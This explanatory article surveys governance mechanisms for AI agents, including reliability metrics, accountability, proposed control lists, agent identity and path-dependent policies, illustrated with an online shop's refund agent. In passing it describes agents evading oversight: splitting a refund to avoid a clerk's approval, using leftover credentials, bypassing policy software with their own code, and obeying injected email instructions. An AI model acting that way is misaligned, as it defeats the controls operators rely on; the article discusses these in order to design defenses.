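# Basic governance mechanisms for reliable, transparent and accountable AI, and how to test whether they work

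## What a basic governance mechanism is and what it means for one to work

AI governance covers the rules, technical controls and institutions that people use to direct AI systems and hold someone accountable for what those systems do. Much of it consists of a few recurring parts: an identifier for each system, a log of what it did, a person who can overrule it, a way to switch it off, a procedure for reporting failures, and an audit by outsiders. Researchers and vendors often call such a part a governance primitive, after the programming term for a simple operation used to build larger ones, though the plainer word "mechanism" usually works as well. A governance primitive does one job in governing an AI system, and other mechanisms depend on it.

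In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) propose a test for which useful controls on AI agents are basic. AI agents are AI systems that choose and carry out actions with tools over many steps. Under the test, a mechanism is basic if its absence leaves a failure that none of the others can repair, and if it can break while the others keep running. For instance, proof of which agent is asking to make a payment does not settle whether that agent may make it, so identity and permission are separate mechanisms. Oswal and Cadeddu, who work for Aurite AI, a company that builds control software for agents, identify five mechanisms and do not rule out a sixth. Other authors divide the mechanisms differently and produce different lists.

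A hypothetical online shop lets an AI agent decide refunds. The shop is the operator, the organisation that runs the system for some purpose, and the company that built the agent is the developer. The agent makes 10,000 decisions a month. In 1% of them, it pays out money the shop did not owe, $80 on average. Wrongful refusals are not counted here because they hurt the customer and not the shop. The 100 wrong payments cost the shop $8,000 a month, or 80 cents per decision. If refund losses are all the shop cares about, it should spend at most 80 cents per decision on preventing them, so a check that costs a dollar per decision would not be worth it even if it caught every error.

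### Reliability, transparency and accountability

The 1% is an average, which is a poor guide to reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) adopts a four-part definition of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people. A reliable agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task (consistency) and keeps working when the wording of a request or the format of the data changes (robustness). Its stated confidence matches how often it is right (predictability), and it does limited damage when it fails (safety).

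The consistency score comes from running each task several times, taking the share *p* of runs that succeed, and averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. An agent that gets a given refund right five times out of ten scores 0 on it, and one that gets it right nine times out of ten scores 0.64. Ten out of ten and zero out of ten both score 1, because the score measures how consistently the agent succeeds or fails. Consistent failures are easier for the shop to manage. If all 100 monthly errors concern gift cards, the shop can prevent them by sending gift-card refunds to a clerk, but it has no such rule if the same number of errors fall at random.

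The safety score is one minus the product of a violation's probability and its expected severity. Rabanser and colleagues keep it out of their overall average because averaging would hide a rare disaster. The shop's $80 average can hide one too, since 99 wrong payments of $10 and one of $7,010 also average $80. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks, without deliberate attacks, and found that two years of gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. Stronger models have come out since, so the current size of that gap is uncertain. For systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability, roughly whether people can undo the damage and whether they can keep control.

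Transparency means that people outside the team running a system can find out how it works and what it has done. It is often confused with accountability. *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (Nguyen, Lins and colleagues, 2024), a review of 67 articles, calls transparency passive, meaning that the information is available to anyone who looks, whereas accountability requires someone to come forward and explain. The review cites an earlier count in which almost half of the papers that used the word "accountability" never defined it.

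A widely used definition of accountability comes from the study of public administration. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, an article about European Union institutions, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a boss, a court, a parliament or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify what it did. The forum can ask questions and reach a verdict, which can have consequences for the actor. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, finds the same parts in Magna Carta. Clause 61 had the barons elect twenty-five of their number, any four of whom could bring a complaint to the king and claim redress, backed by military force.

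Scholars disagree about whether the consequences belong in the definition. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, because without it the actor is only providing information. But he uses the softer word "consequences" because an ombudsman, who in many countries cannot punish anyone, may still get wrongs put right. The forum also doesn't have to impose the consequences itself. For example, an audit office exposes waste, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. Similarly, many outside examiners of AI can publish their findings but cannot impose fines. Their work counts towards accountability if somebody with power over the developer or operator is likely to act on it.

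In the more workable version of Kun's account, the forum questions a responsible party about the AI, though the same chapter sometimes reads as if the AI itself had to answer. The responsible party can be hard to identify. The company that trained the model, the firm that turned it into an agent, the shop, and the employee who wrote the refund policy may all have contributed to one bad payment. Nguyen and colleagues discuss this difficulty as the problem of many hands.

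Bovens's definition also applies only to past conduct. A clerk's approval before a payment is therefore a control, and becomes part of accountability only when the clerk later has to justify it.

Much recent writing on agents uses "accountability" more narrowly. In *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026), accountability requires that people can attribute and explain an agent's decisions. The main tool is a "decision journal" that records inputs, policy conditions, reasoning, actions, and any human approvals and overrides. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for a similar record under the name "auditability", which seems the better word because a journal supplies material for an explanation but doesn't oblige anyone to give one or entitle anyone to ask for one. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) adds a named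 human owner for every AI identity, so that a forum would have someone to question. Company rules, a contract or the law must still establish the forum and give it the power to act on the answer.

As with a log, no one is responsible for examining an incident report unless it is sent to a specific recipient. Kun points out that a forum usually knows less than the actor and depends on the actor's cooperation. Conventional logs do little to help, because the party whose conduct is in question writes, stores and displays them. Oswal and Cadeddu consider such logs adequate for finding bugs but not for disputes.

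### Presence, operation and effect

Evidence about a governance mechanism comes at three levels: presence, meaning that the mechanism exists; operation, meaning that it does its job when needed; and effect, meaning that it changes an outcome. Presence alone is not enough, since a shop can have a log, a stop button and an audit contract and still lose $8,000 a month.

A smoke alarm is present if it is on the ceiling, operates if it sounds when the kitchen fills with smoke, and has an effect if it leads to fewer deaths and smaller fires. *Burn Prevention in the Home* (Lord, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) states that working smoke alarms can halve the risk of death, a benefit that depends heavily on the alarms working. It also reports that an American Red Cross campaign has installed 3,155,254 alarms, which is a figure about presence, and saved 2,479 lives, which is a claim about effect. *Smoke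 Alarms for Informal Settlements* followed alarms in a Cape Town settlement for twelve months and counted eleven activations in real fires. In one of them, an alarm woke a neighbour, who raised the others, and residents stopped the fire from spreading after it had destroyed four dwellings. The alarm had operated, but its effect was the additional damage the fire would have done without it, which nobody could observe directly.

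Computer security has a similar division. The *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), from the US standards agency NIST, has assessors determine whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome".

In practice, a mechanism can meet one of these levels and fail another. Oswal and Cadeddu admit that a component of their own system meant to verify records verified none for fifty days while its status read "ready". The status was based on the absence of errors, and a disconnected component produces none. They now distinguish "built" from "wired". Their evidence for the design as a whole goes roughly as far as showing that it is wired. Most of the design runs in a small number of private pilots, and they claim no measured outcomes.

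A mechanism can also operate faultlessly and change very little. Suppose the shop requires a clerk to approve refunds above $100. Every such refund may go to the clerk, but most of the wrong payments may be around $80 and need no approval. The rule has an effect if the shop's monthly loss falls below $8,000 because of it, and finding that out requires comparing losses with and without the rule.

### One refund, step by step

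A customer writes that a pair of $80 headphones arrived broken. A clerk had already refunded the order by phone the week before, but the AI agent refunds it again.

Before paying the refund, the shop's systems had to establish which agent was requesting it. In Oswal and Cadeddu's design, the platform issues a credential that expires within minutes and is based on facts the agent cannot choose, such as where it runs and under which account. *Who Governs the Machine?* also proposes tying the agent's identifier to the model version and configuration, and including it in every log entry. Shops that skip identification tend to give the agent an employee's login, so every later record shows the employee making the refund.

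The log should hold the customer's message, the order look-up and its result, and the amount and time of the payment. Whoever investigates should check the look-up result first. If it included the earlier refund, the agent ignored that refund and is at fault. If it did not, phone refunds never reach the database that the agent reads, and a better model would make the same mistake.

Approval has to come before the money moves, because a later decision can't stop the payment. It also has to be based on the particular payment, since permission to use the payment system doesn't specify which payments the agent may make. The shop tries to specify this with a $100 limit. The headphones cost $80, so no clerk sees the request.

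On Thursday somebody notices three double refunds and switches the agent off. Oswal and Cadeddu's software checks the switch each time the agent requests permission, so the agent's next payment would fail. If the shop only stopped renewing the agent's credential, it would have to wait for the old one to expire, and each extra day would cost about $267 at the shop's usual error rate. Neither method recovers the $80 already lost, which the shop would have to do separately.

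The clerk then reports the double refunds to the manager and the developer. The developer needs to know because the same agent may be deciding refunds in other shops, where nobody has yet realized that a few odd payments are related.

At the end of the quarter, an outside auditor compares a sample of decisions with the shop's bank statements, because a log contains only what somebody set it up to record. If about 1% of decisions were wrong, a random sample of 100 would include no wrong ones about 37% of the time, so finding no errors in a sample that small is weak evidence that there are none. The auditor also needs to draw the sample from the complete record. Oswal and Cadeddu warn that a batch can leave out entries even when every entry in it is authentic.

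All six steps would look the same if someone had tampered beforehand with the refund tool description that the agent reads. Oswal and Cadeddu therefore treat checking the agent's components as a separate mechanism. They concede that their system does not yet make this check when an agent asks for permission.

Nobody has yet had to answer for the $80. That requires a forum, and the shop's finance director could act as one. The director could ask the head of customer service why the agent could not see phone refunds, find the explanation poor, and withdraw the agent's right to pay until someone has fixed the database. Kun places such a repair at the end of the accountability process, after judgement and sanction, because the process aims to improve future conduct and punishment is a means to that end.

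### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

In the European Union, the AI Act makes several of these mechanisms compulsory, mainly for high-risk systems. These include AI for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. Chapter III contains most of the duties, among them technical documentation (Article 11), automatic logs (Articles 12 and 19), human oversight, including a means of stopping the system (Article 14), and quality management (Article 17). Articles 72 and 73 add monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, moved Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which define high-risk systems and set the main duties,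 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. A high-risk system put on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The shop's refund agent is almost certainly not high-risk. The main duty that applies to it is in Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026 and requires that customers be able to tell they are dealing with an AI system.

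## The minimal sets that have been proposed

The AI Act's duties cover many kinds of system, while several groups have tried to list the few mechanisms that every AI agent needs. Their lists have three to ten items and overlap a good deal, but the groups disagree on basic points, such as whether identity is a separate mechanism.

### Seven lists from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit and colleagues, December 2023) was an early list of seven practices, and later guidance still borrows from it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, cite it for the idea that some actions should be impossible for an agent and others should require fresh approval from a person. They also cite its proposal for a ledger where users can check what an agent did instead of approving every step. In January 2024, Chan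 and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, proposed just three measures in *Visibility into AI Agents*. These measures give people information about agents but don't limit what agents can do.

The lists from 2026 have more varied purposes. In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) design a marketplace where agents with different owners trade on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. They name four primitives and consider an agent economy ungovernable if it lacks any of them. They base this claim on institutional economics, since they had designed their two main experiments but not yet run them.

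Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote its list for companies that deploy agents. The current version of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) dates from May and incorporates comments from more than 60 companies. It distinguishes between restricting an agent's action-space, which is what its tools and permissions let it do, and restricting its autonomy, which is how far it decides for itself how to reach a goal. The online shop could restrict its refund agent's action-space by letting it look up orders but not pay refunds, or restrict its autonomy by letting it pay only by following a fixed procedure.

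Bengio and colleagues started from hazards that standards bodies and security agencies had already identified. They matched each hazard with a principle and looked for developers and governments that already applied it. This method finds what many organisations agree on, but gives no reason to think the resulting ten principles are the fewest possible. Bengio and colleagues call their findings exploratory, and some of the principles are more established than others. Limiting an agent's access is already common practice, whereas keeping groups of interacting agents stable is still a research problem.

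Oswal and Cadeddu's five primitives followed in August. The newest list appeared in October, three months after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency), sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes it as the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the closed environments in which developers test models. The document also advises developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit weak points in security.

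| Set | Date | Authors' affiliation | Main use | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit and colleagues | December 2023 | OpenAI | Agents in general | Suitability for the task; limits and approvals; default behaviour; legibility; automatic monitoring; attributability; interruptibility |
| Chan and colleagues | January 2024 | Centre for the Governance of AI, universities | Making agents visible | Identifiers; real-time monitoring; activity logs |
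| Ruan and Zhang | April 2026 | NetX Foundation | Markets of agents with different owners | Rules that agents cannot change; rewards and penalties; tamper-evident record; publicly readable rules |
| IMDA | May 2026 | Government of Singapore | Companies that deploy agents | Early limits on risk; human accountability; technical controls and processes; end-user responsibility |
| Bengio and colleagues | July 2026 | Universities, AI developers, governments, non-profits | Developers and operators of agents | Least privilege (no more access than the task needs); traceable identity; auditability; validated deployment; adversarial resilience; multi-agent stability; runtime assurance; interruptibility; legibility; human oversight |
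| Oswal and Cadeddu | August 2026 | Aurite AI, a vendor | Companies controlling agents while they run | Discovery; identity; governance; attestation; supply chain |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | October 2026 | US government | Training and testing of highly capable agents | Technical controls; staff readiness; monitoring; protection of the monitors; evidence; shutdown; checks on containment before restart; coordination with affected parties; notice to government; public information |

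### What the US agencies call a control incident

The US practices center on a new term, "SI control incident". SI stands for super intelligence, which has been the US administration's official name for all AI since September 2026, so the term covers ordinary agents too. NIST, NSA and CISA define it as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These may be explicit or implicit, but they must be intended to define the agent's task or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. A near miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

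The definition of a control incident does not require harm or an effect on anyone outside the organisation, but it does depend on where the instruction came from. If a customer's email contains a hidden instruction to pay $500 and the refund agent follows it, the agencies count the payment as instructed. It is therefore not a control incident, though the shop may have suffered a cyberattack.

The duplicate headphone refund almost certainly falls outside the definition too, because the agent made an $80 mistake while doing the job the shop gave it. An agent that split a $150 refund into two $75 payments to stay under the $100 limit for a clerk's approval would come much closer to meeting the definition, because it would defeat a control meant to involve a person. The definition suits a laboratory worried about agents escaping their limits, but a shop that recorded only control incidents would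 miss most of the errors that cost it $8,000 a month.

### The argument for five mechanisms

Oswal and Cadeddu derive their set of five mechanisms from a single action, such as a payment. They ask what a company must know before it allows the action and what it must be able to prove afterwards. They then apply their test for a basic mechanism to each one.

Discovery means finding out which agents exist. Suppose an employee connects a second agent to the shop's payment account and tells nobody. The identity system authenticates only agents that identify themselves, the permission system checks only agents that request permission, and the record covers only agents that took part. The new agent does none of these things, so somebody has to look for it in code, in running software and among the credentials the company has issued. The best clues are mismatches between these sources, such as a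 running program whose credential doesn't appear in any of the code.

The shop may know that it has three agents, but it needs identity to establish which of them is requesting $80 now. Oswal and Cadeddu use "governance" more narrowly than usual, to mean deciding in advance whether the agent may take a particular action. Proof of identity does not settle whether the action is allowed, and a record comes too late to do so. Attestation is a record that someone outside the company can verify, so the permission system's own confirmation of its decisions does not qualify.

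The last mechanism, supply chain, covers the agent's model, prompt template, software libraries and tool descriptions. According to the proposal, the other four mechanisms would not detect tampering with these components. A check before launch could miss it too, because a component can change between that check and the next request.

### How well the argument holds up

All five failures are plausible, but some of the mechanisms, such as discovery, are less distinct from the others than the argument suggests. In Oswal and Cadeddu's pilots, the part of discovery that runs covers only known agents. When one attempts an action that no rule defines, it refuses the action and adds it to a list for the operator. This is useful, but it is a by-product of the permission system, so by their own test it is not a separate mechanism. The search for unknown agents passes that test, but it exists only as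 a software library that no system runs yet.

Identity checks can also cover some of what supply-chain checks cover. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes storing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the agent's definition, when a company registers an agent. Before each task, software computes the hash again and rejects the agent if it has changed. This would catch a change to any prompt or tool description included in the definition. It would not establish that the registered version was safe, and it could miss a new model behind the same web address. A separate check of the components is therefore still needed, though it would have less to cover than in the five-part scheme.

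The proposed sets differ most in how they treat identity. Ruan and Zhang considered making it the fifth item on their list, but counted it as part of the record of past behaviour instead, because they argue that an identity has no value for governance without that record. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026), an analysis of five protocols that agents use to work together, classes identity and discovery as coordination rather than governance. It lists membership, deliberation, voting, dissent, escalation and audit as the governance functions, because its subject is how a community of agents could make decisions together.

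Ruan and Zhang's reason for rejecting identity would also rule out most other mechanisms. For example, a record that does not establish who acted is no more useful than an identity without a record. A better test is whether another mechanism could replace identity, and a record cannot. If two agents can use the same name, the ledger will mix up their histories however reliably it stores them. Ruan and Zhang's own design binds every agent to a human owner and has a registrar to verify identities. Their disagreement with Oswal and Cadeddu is therefore mostly about whether to list identity separately, since a company following either list would have to build an identity system.

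More seriously, the five mechanisms leave out incident reporting, redress for people an agent has harmed, and outside audits, although each of these passes the same test. Even if the shop runs all five perfectly, the agent can still make 100 wrong payments a month, because the rules allow refunds of up to $100, and the record of those payments will be complete and authentic. None of the mechanisms warns other shops that use the same agent or gets a customer a refund that the agent wrongly refused. Nor does anyone independent examine whether $100 was a sensible limit, since verifying a record establishes that it is genuine and complete, not whether the decisions in it were good.

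These omissions follow from the question Oswal and Cadeddu start with, which is what a company needs in order to permit an action and prove what happened. A set can be minimal only relative to such a question, and a customer would instead ask who is responsible, where to complain and who pays. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the US practices from this perspective, arguing that they leave victims exposed. The practices advise developers to set up a channel for reports from affected outsiders and to coordinate with them, but none of the ten is about compensation.

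Even for companies, the five are not always necessary. Oswal and Cadeddu concede that simpler checks inside the agent's program are enough if the agent has a few fixed actions, stays within one organisation's systems, and no one else needs proof of what it did. The refund agent has few actions, but a customer or bank may well dispute one of its payments.

The list may also reflect who wrote it. Oswal and Cadeddu include the supply chain, which their control software does not yet check, and present this as a sign that they did not simply list what they had built. But Aurite AI already has separate supply-chain tools, one of them in private pilots, so all five items still match things the company makes. This does not refute the argument for any of the five, but it makes the absence of redress and outside audit less surprising, since both depend more on institutions than on software.

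### Rules that depend on earlier actions

Another problem is that two actions that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Adding items to the list would not solve this. In Oswal and Cadeddu's worked example, the permission system evaluates an email by the type of action and its details, such as the recipient, but doesn't use the agent's earlier steps. Kaptein and colleagues, at Eindhoven University of Technology and the company Kyvvu, argue that rules need to depend on an agent's path, the sequence of steps it has taken in its current task.

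In their basic example, an agent reads a database and then emails someone outside the company. Its permissions allow each step, but together the steps may leak confidential data. Removing either permission would prevent the leak, but it would also prevent ordinary work that needs both.

Kaptein and colleagues therefore define each policy as a function, *π*(*A*, *P*, *s*, *Σ*), whose value is the probability that the agent's next action would break the policy. *A* is the agent's identity, including its owner and purpose, *P* is its path so far, and *s* is the proposed action, including its inputs. *Σ* is a shared record of relevant facts about all the organisation's agents, such as which of them has seen which kind of data. The function must be deterministic so that an auditor who later enters the same inputs gets the same result.

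Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only *A* and the type of action. It scores permitted actions 0 and forbidden actions 1. In the example, the database read and the email both score 0, whatever their order.

A policy against leaks can use the agent's path instead. Kaptein and colleagues give each data source a sensitivity level and calculate a score by dividing the highest level the agent has accessed by the top of the scale. If a database has a sensitivity of 8 out of 10, an external email sent after reading it scores 0.8. The same email scores 0 if the agent has not accessed sensitive data. The organisation decides which scores should block the action and which should require a person's approval.

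When several policies apply, Kaptein and colleagues combine their scores with the formula 1 − (1 − *π*₁)(1 − *π*₂)…, which they describe as the probability of breaking at least one policy. The formula gives that probability only if the violations are independent. Two overlapping policies that each give an email 0.8 would produce a combined score of 0.96, even if they describe the same risk.

The organisation aims to get as much useful work as possible from its agents while keeping the expected number of violations within a fixed limit. It needs both parts because blocking every task would prevent all violations but also stop all the work. Checking the path need not be slow, because for most policies the software can keep a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity so far and whether a person has given approval, instead of rereading every step.

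The shop could use a path policy to catch split refunds. If the agent pays $75 twice on a $150 order, each payment is below the limit, but a rule that adds up earlier payments would send the second one to a clerk. The headphone refund is harder to catch because a clerk made the first payment by phone, so that payment does not appear in the agent's path. A policy could take it into account only if the shop also entered phone refunds in *Σ*.

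Kaptein and colleagues have not tested their conceptual framework in experiments, and they acknowledge that setting the probabilities accurately is an open problem. Prevention also depends on every action passing through the software that evaluates the policies, and an agent that can write and run its own code may bypass that software.

This approach needs fewer separate mechanisms than the five-part list. Identity becomes one input, a human approval becomes a step in the path, and evaluating the policies also produces the audit trail. But the function cannot establish that its inputs are true. Someone still has to prove that *A* is the right agent, make sure that *P* is complete, and find the agents that never send their actions for evaluation. Oswal and Cadeddu's case for separate mechanisms is strongest for these tasks.

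### Which mechanisms recur

All seven lists include some record of what agents did, whether as an activity log, an audit ledger, attestation or evidence. Six include limits on an agent's actions, and the exception is the list by Chan and colleagues, which covers only visibility. Five include identity, if OpenAI's "attributability" counts. Five also include monitoring, but they are a slightly different five.

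The proposals overlap less on human control. OpenAI, IMDA, and Bengio and colleagues include human approval of important actions. OpenAI, Bengio and colleagues, and the US agencies list stopping an agent as a separate item, whereas Oswal and Cadeddu put their off switch under governance.

These counts overstate the agreement, because the lists are not independent. Officials from IMDA helped run the Singapore Consensus, and Chan contributed to it. Its companion report draws on OpenAI's practices and Singapore's framework.

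Other mechanisms appear in only one or two lists. Oswal and Cadeddu make checking an agent's components a separate item, while Bengio and colleagues include it under adversarial resilience. Two lists include outside examination as part of a larger item. The US agencies advise developers to work with independent auditors, and Bengio and colleagues assign third-party evaluators to test agents before deployment. Only the US agencies give incident reporting its own items, and only IMDA makes end users' responsibilities a main heading.

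Financial penalties appear only in Ruan and Zhang's list. Under their default settings, an agent must deposit 1,000 units of currency to join the market. It also makes a deposit for each task and loses 500 units of it if its software does not match the version it registered. No list includes compensation for victims. The closest provision is in Ruan and Zhang's draft contract code, which pays half of each forfeited sum into an insurance pool.

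## Inventories and identifiers for AI systems

Most of the proposed lists include identity, because a record is of little use if nobody can tell which system acted and for whom. Suppose the shop's log shows an $80 refund for the headphones on Tuesday at 14:05. The shop needs to know which program paid the refund to decide what to repair or switch off, and on whose authority the program acted to know who must explain the payment.

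### How borrowed credentials hide an agent

A credential is whatever a person or program presents to gain access, such as a password, key or certificate. If the refund agent uses a clerk's login, the clerk can't show that the agent made the double refund, and a dishonest clerk could pay a friend and blame the agent. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* warns that sharing credentials undermines non-repudiation, the assurance that people can't credibly deny a transaction they made. The same problem arises when an agent runs on an employee's computer under the employee's account.

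Many agents instead use an API key, a fixed string that software presents to an online service. A key doesn't prove identity, since anyone who obtains it can use it. If three agents share a key, the log can't show which of them made a wrong payment, and cancelling the key stops all three. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of about 80 sources, cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities and 45.6% run them on shared keys.

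### Finding the agents

An identity system covers only the agents that use it, so the shop also needs an inventory. Keeping one by hand is rarely practical. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million machine identities in companies, which found 144 for every human identity. That count includes ordinary service accounts and keys, so we can't tell from it how many agents there are.

Oswal and Cadeddu propose comparing lists of the agents found in code, in running software and among issued credentials. The mismatches have different likely explanations:

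| In the code | Running | Own credential | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Nobody ever launched the agent | Nothing yet |
| Yes | No | Yes | The agent has retired, but its credential still works | Cancel the credential |
| Yes | Yes | No | The agent borrows a login or a shared key | Give it its own credential |
| No | Yes | Yes | Someone built the agent outside the company's code | Find its owner or stop it |
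| No | No | Yes | The credential is left over, or a program elsewhere uses it | Check for recent use, then cancel it |

NIST warns that an agent looking for a way to reach its goal may find a leftover credential and use it to gain more access. This method is most likely to miss an agent that an employee built with an outside service and runs under a personal login, because the agent may appear on none of the three lists. Network traffic might still reveal it, as might unusual activity such as refunds issued from a clerk's account at three in the morning.

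Oswal and Cadeddu's list of attempted actions that no rule defines has one row per type of action, because an agent may retry a refused action endlessly and would fill a table that had a row for every attempt. Each row records the names of the action's inputs but not their values, since nobody has yet decided which values are sensitive.

### Issuing an identity

An identifier can refer to a model, a model with a particular prompt and tools, or one running copy of that setup. The refund agent's model may serve thousands of other companies, so a hash of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, cannot single out the shop's agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) therefore calls such a hash a partial identifier. The agent's prompt and tools help distinguish it, but the shop may run fifty copies with the same setup. To trace one payment, the shop has to know which copy handled it.

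Oswal and Cadeddu's design gives each running copy its own identity in four steps:

1. The agent's program starts, together with a small helper program, called a sidecar, that requests a credential for it.
2. The identity service checks where the program runs and under which account.
3. If these facts match a registered agent, the service issues a short-lived credential, and the helper keeps renewing it.
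4. The agent presents the credential whenever it connects to another system, which can then record the identity with each action.

The last step fails if the receiving system reads the agent's name from the message, because the agent could then write any name. Oswal and Cadeddu therefore take the identity from the encrypted connection. NIST also recommends tokens that work only for a program that can prove it holds a matching secret key, which makes a stolen token less useful.

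If a customer's message tricks the refund agent into paying $90, the payment still carries a valid identity, which lets the shop trace the payment but doesn't prevent the loss.

The helper program is also the largest obstacle to adoption that Oswal and Cadeddu have encountered, because every agent needs an extra container, a registration entry and a change to how the company deploys it. Their fully governed agent needs several times as much code as an ungoverned one, although later agents can reuse most of it.

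### Linking an agent to a person

If the customer's own AI assistant asks for the refund, the shop has to establish that the assistant acts for the person who bought the headphones. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose authenticated delegation, a way for outsiders to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted the action. It extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let people log in to one site with an account from another or give an app access to their calendar.

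The customer logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, and registers the assistant there. The provider issues one token that identifies the customer and another that describes the assistant. The customer then signs a third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two, limits what the assistant may do, and has an expiry date. The shop checks all three before it discusses the refund. If another agent presents a copy of the delegation token, the reference to the assistant will not match.

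Delegation gets harder when an agent passes work to another agent. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the login standard, requires systems to check the whole chain of delegation and forbids any agent from passing on more permission than it has. Otsuka and colleagues found that OAuth handles a single step well but that no deployed standard verifies longer chains. Limiting each agent's permission also doesn't cap combined spending. An agent with a $100 limit could create two helpers with $100 limits, which together could spend $200. Preventing this would also require a shared budget.

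### Public IDs and registries

Most credentials work only inside one company or service. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID that an agent could show anywhere. It would contain a unique identifier for one instance, roughly a single chat session or one user's running agent, along with attributes of that instance such as its safety documents, past incidents and the agents that created it. An aircraft's tail number similarly links to that plane's maintenance and incident history.

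In one hypothetical case, a user tells an agent to make scam calls, and the agent creates sub-agents through several AI companies. The phone service records each sub-agent's ID, and the police follow the links from those IDs back to the original agent and its user. The police might be able to do the same with internet addresses, so the IDs may only save time. If the phone service didn't require IDs, a scammer could also run agents without them.

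An attacker might alter an ID on its way to the recipient, forge one in somebody else's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encryption protects against alteration, and digital signatures protect against forgery. Protecting against the third attack requires a verifiable link between the ID and the agent's output. If any of these protections fails, an innocent user may be blamed, so *IDs for AI Systems* advises investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

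*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) leaves open whether there should be a public registry. *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes one candidate, the Agent Name Service, a draft open specification that connects an agent's name to an internet domain, a certificate and a public record of its registration. Such a registry could confirm that an agent belongs to the shop's domain, but the shop would still have to say which employee is responsible for the agent.

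Government work is at an early stage. US intelligence official Doug Cossa said in August 2026 that the government had no unified system for identifying AI agents across agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is planning a project on the subject. In February, it asked basic questions in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), such as what information an agent's identity must include and whether it should last for one task or permanently. NCCoE received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The center has since published a summary of the comments, but its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still invites views on the project's scope.

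### Checking the action instead of the agent

In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) argues that governance should apply to consequential actions rather than to the agents that request them. Before a doctor prescribes a controlled drug, for example, hospitals and regulators require a patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence, each from a separate source, but they don't monitor the doctor's reasoning.

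Under this model the refund agent cannot pay anyone itself. It sends a proposed action to a central hub, which replies with a random identifier for that one action and a list of the evidence required. The agent collects signed statements (attestations) from independent sources. Each includes the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent cannot reuse an old statement or one made for another refund. The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, checks that all the required evidence is present, and applies a fixed rule to either make or refuse the payment.

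For the headphones, the order system could confirm the purchase, the warehouse could confirm the damage, and the payment processor could confirm that there had been no earlier refund. If the processor's records included refunds by phone, its check would have stopped the double refund, whichever agent requested it. An identity system would have let the payment through and recorded who made it. However, the shop can spend at most 80 cents per decision, and three outside checks may cost more than that. Salfeld-Nebgen recommends the model for high-stakes actions and warns that it may be disproportionate for routine ones.

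But evidence about an action still needs a responsible party. A signature proves that the warehouse said the headphones were broken, not that they were, and somebody at the warehouse has to answer for a false statement. An agent can also collect all the right evidence for a bad purpose, which Salfeld-Nebgen compares to a doctor writing a procedurally correct prescription for an illegitimate reason. Even that prescription requires a valid licence belonging to someone. Because AI agents are not legal entities, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes identity binding, which means authenticating a person or company and linking them to an agent or its actions. Courts may look for a responsible party even without identity binding. South and colleagues describe a case in which Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer, but the judge held the airline responsible.

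Evidence checks also work only if agents cannot reach the money without passing them. An agent that an employee has connected directly to the payment account never contacts the hub, so the shop still needs its inventory of credentials. The sensible combination for the shop is probably one quick check for earlier refunds on every payment and a named owner for every agent.

### Privacy and adoption

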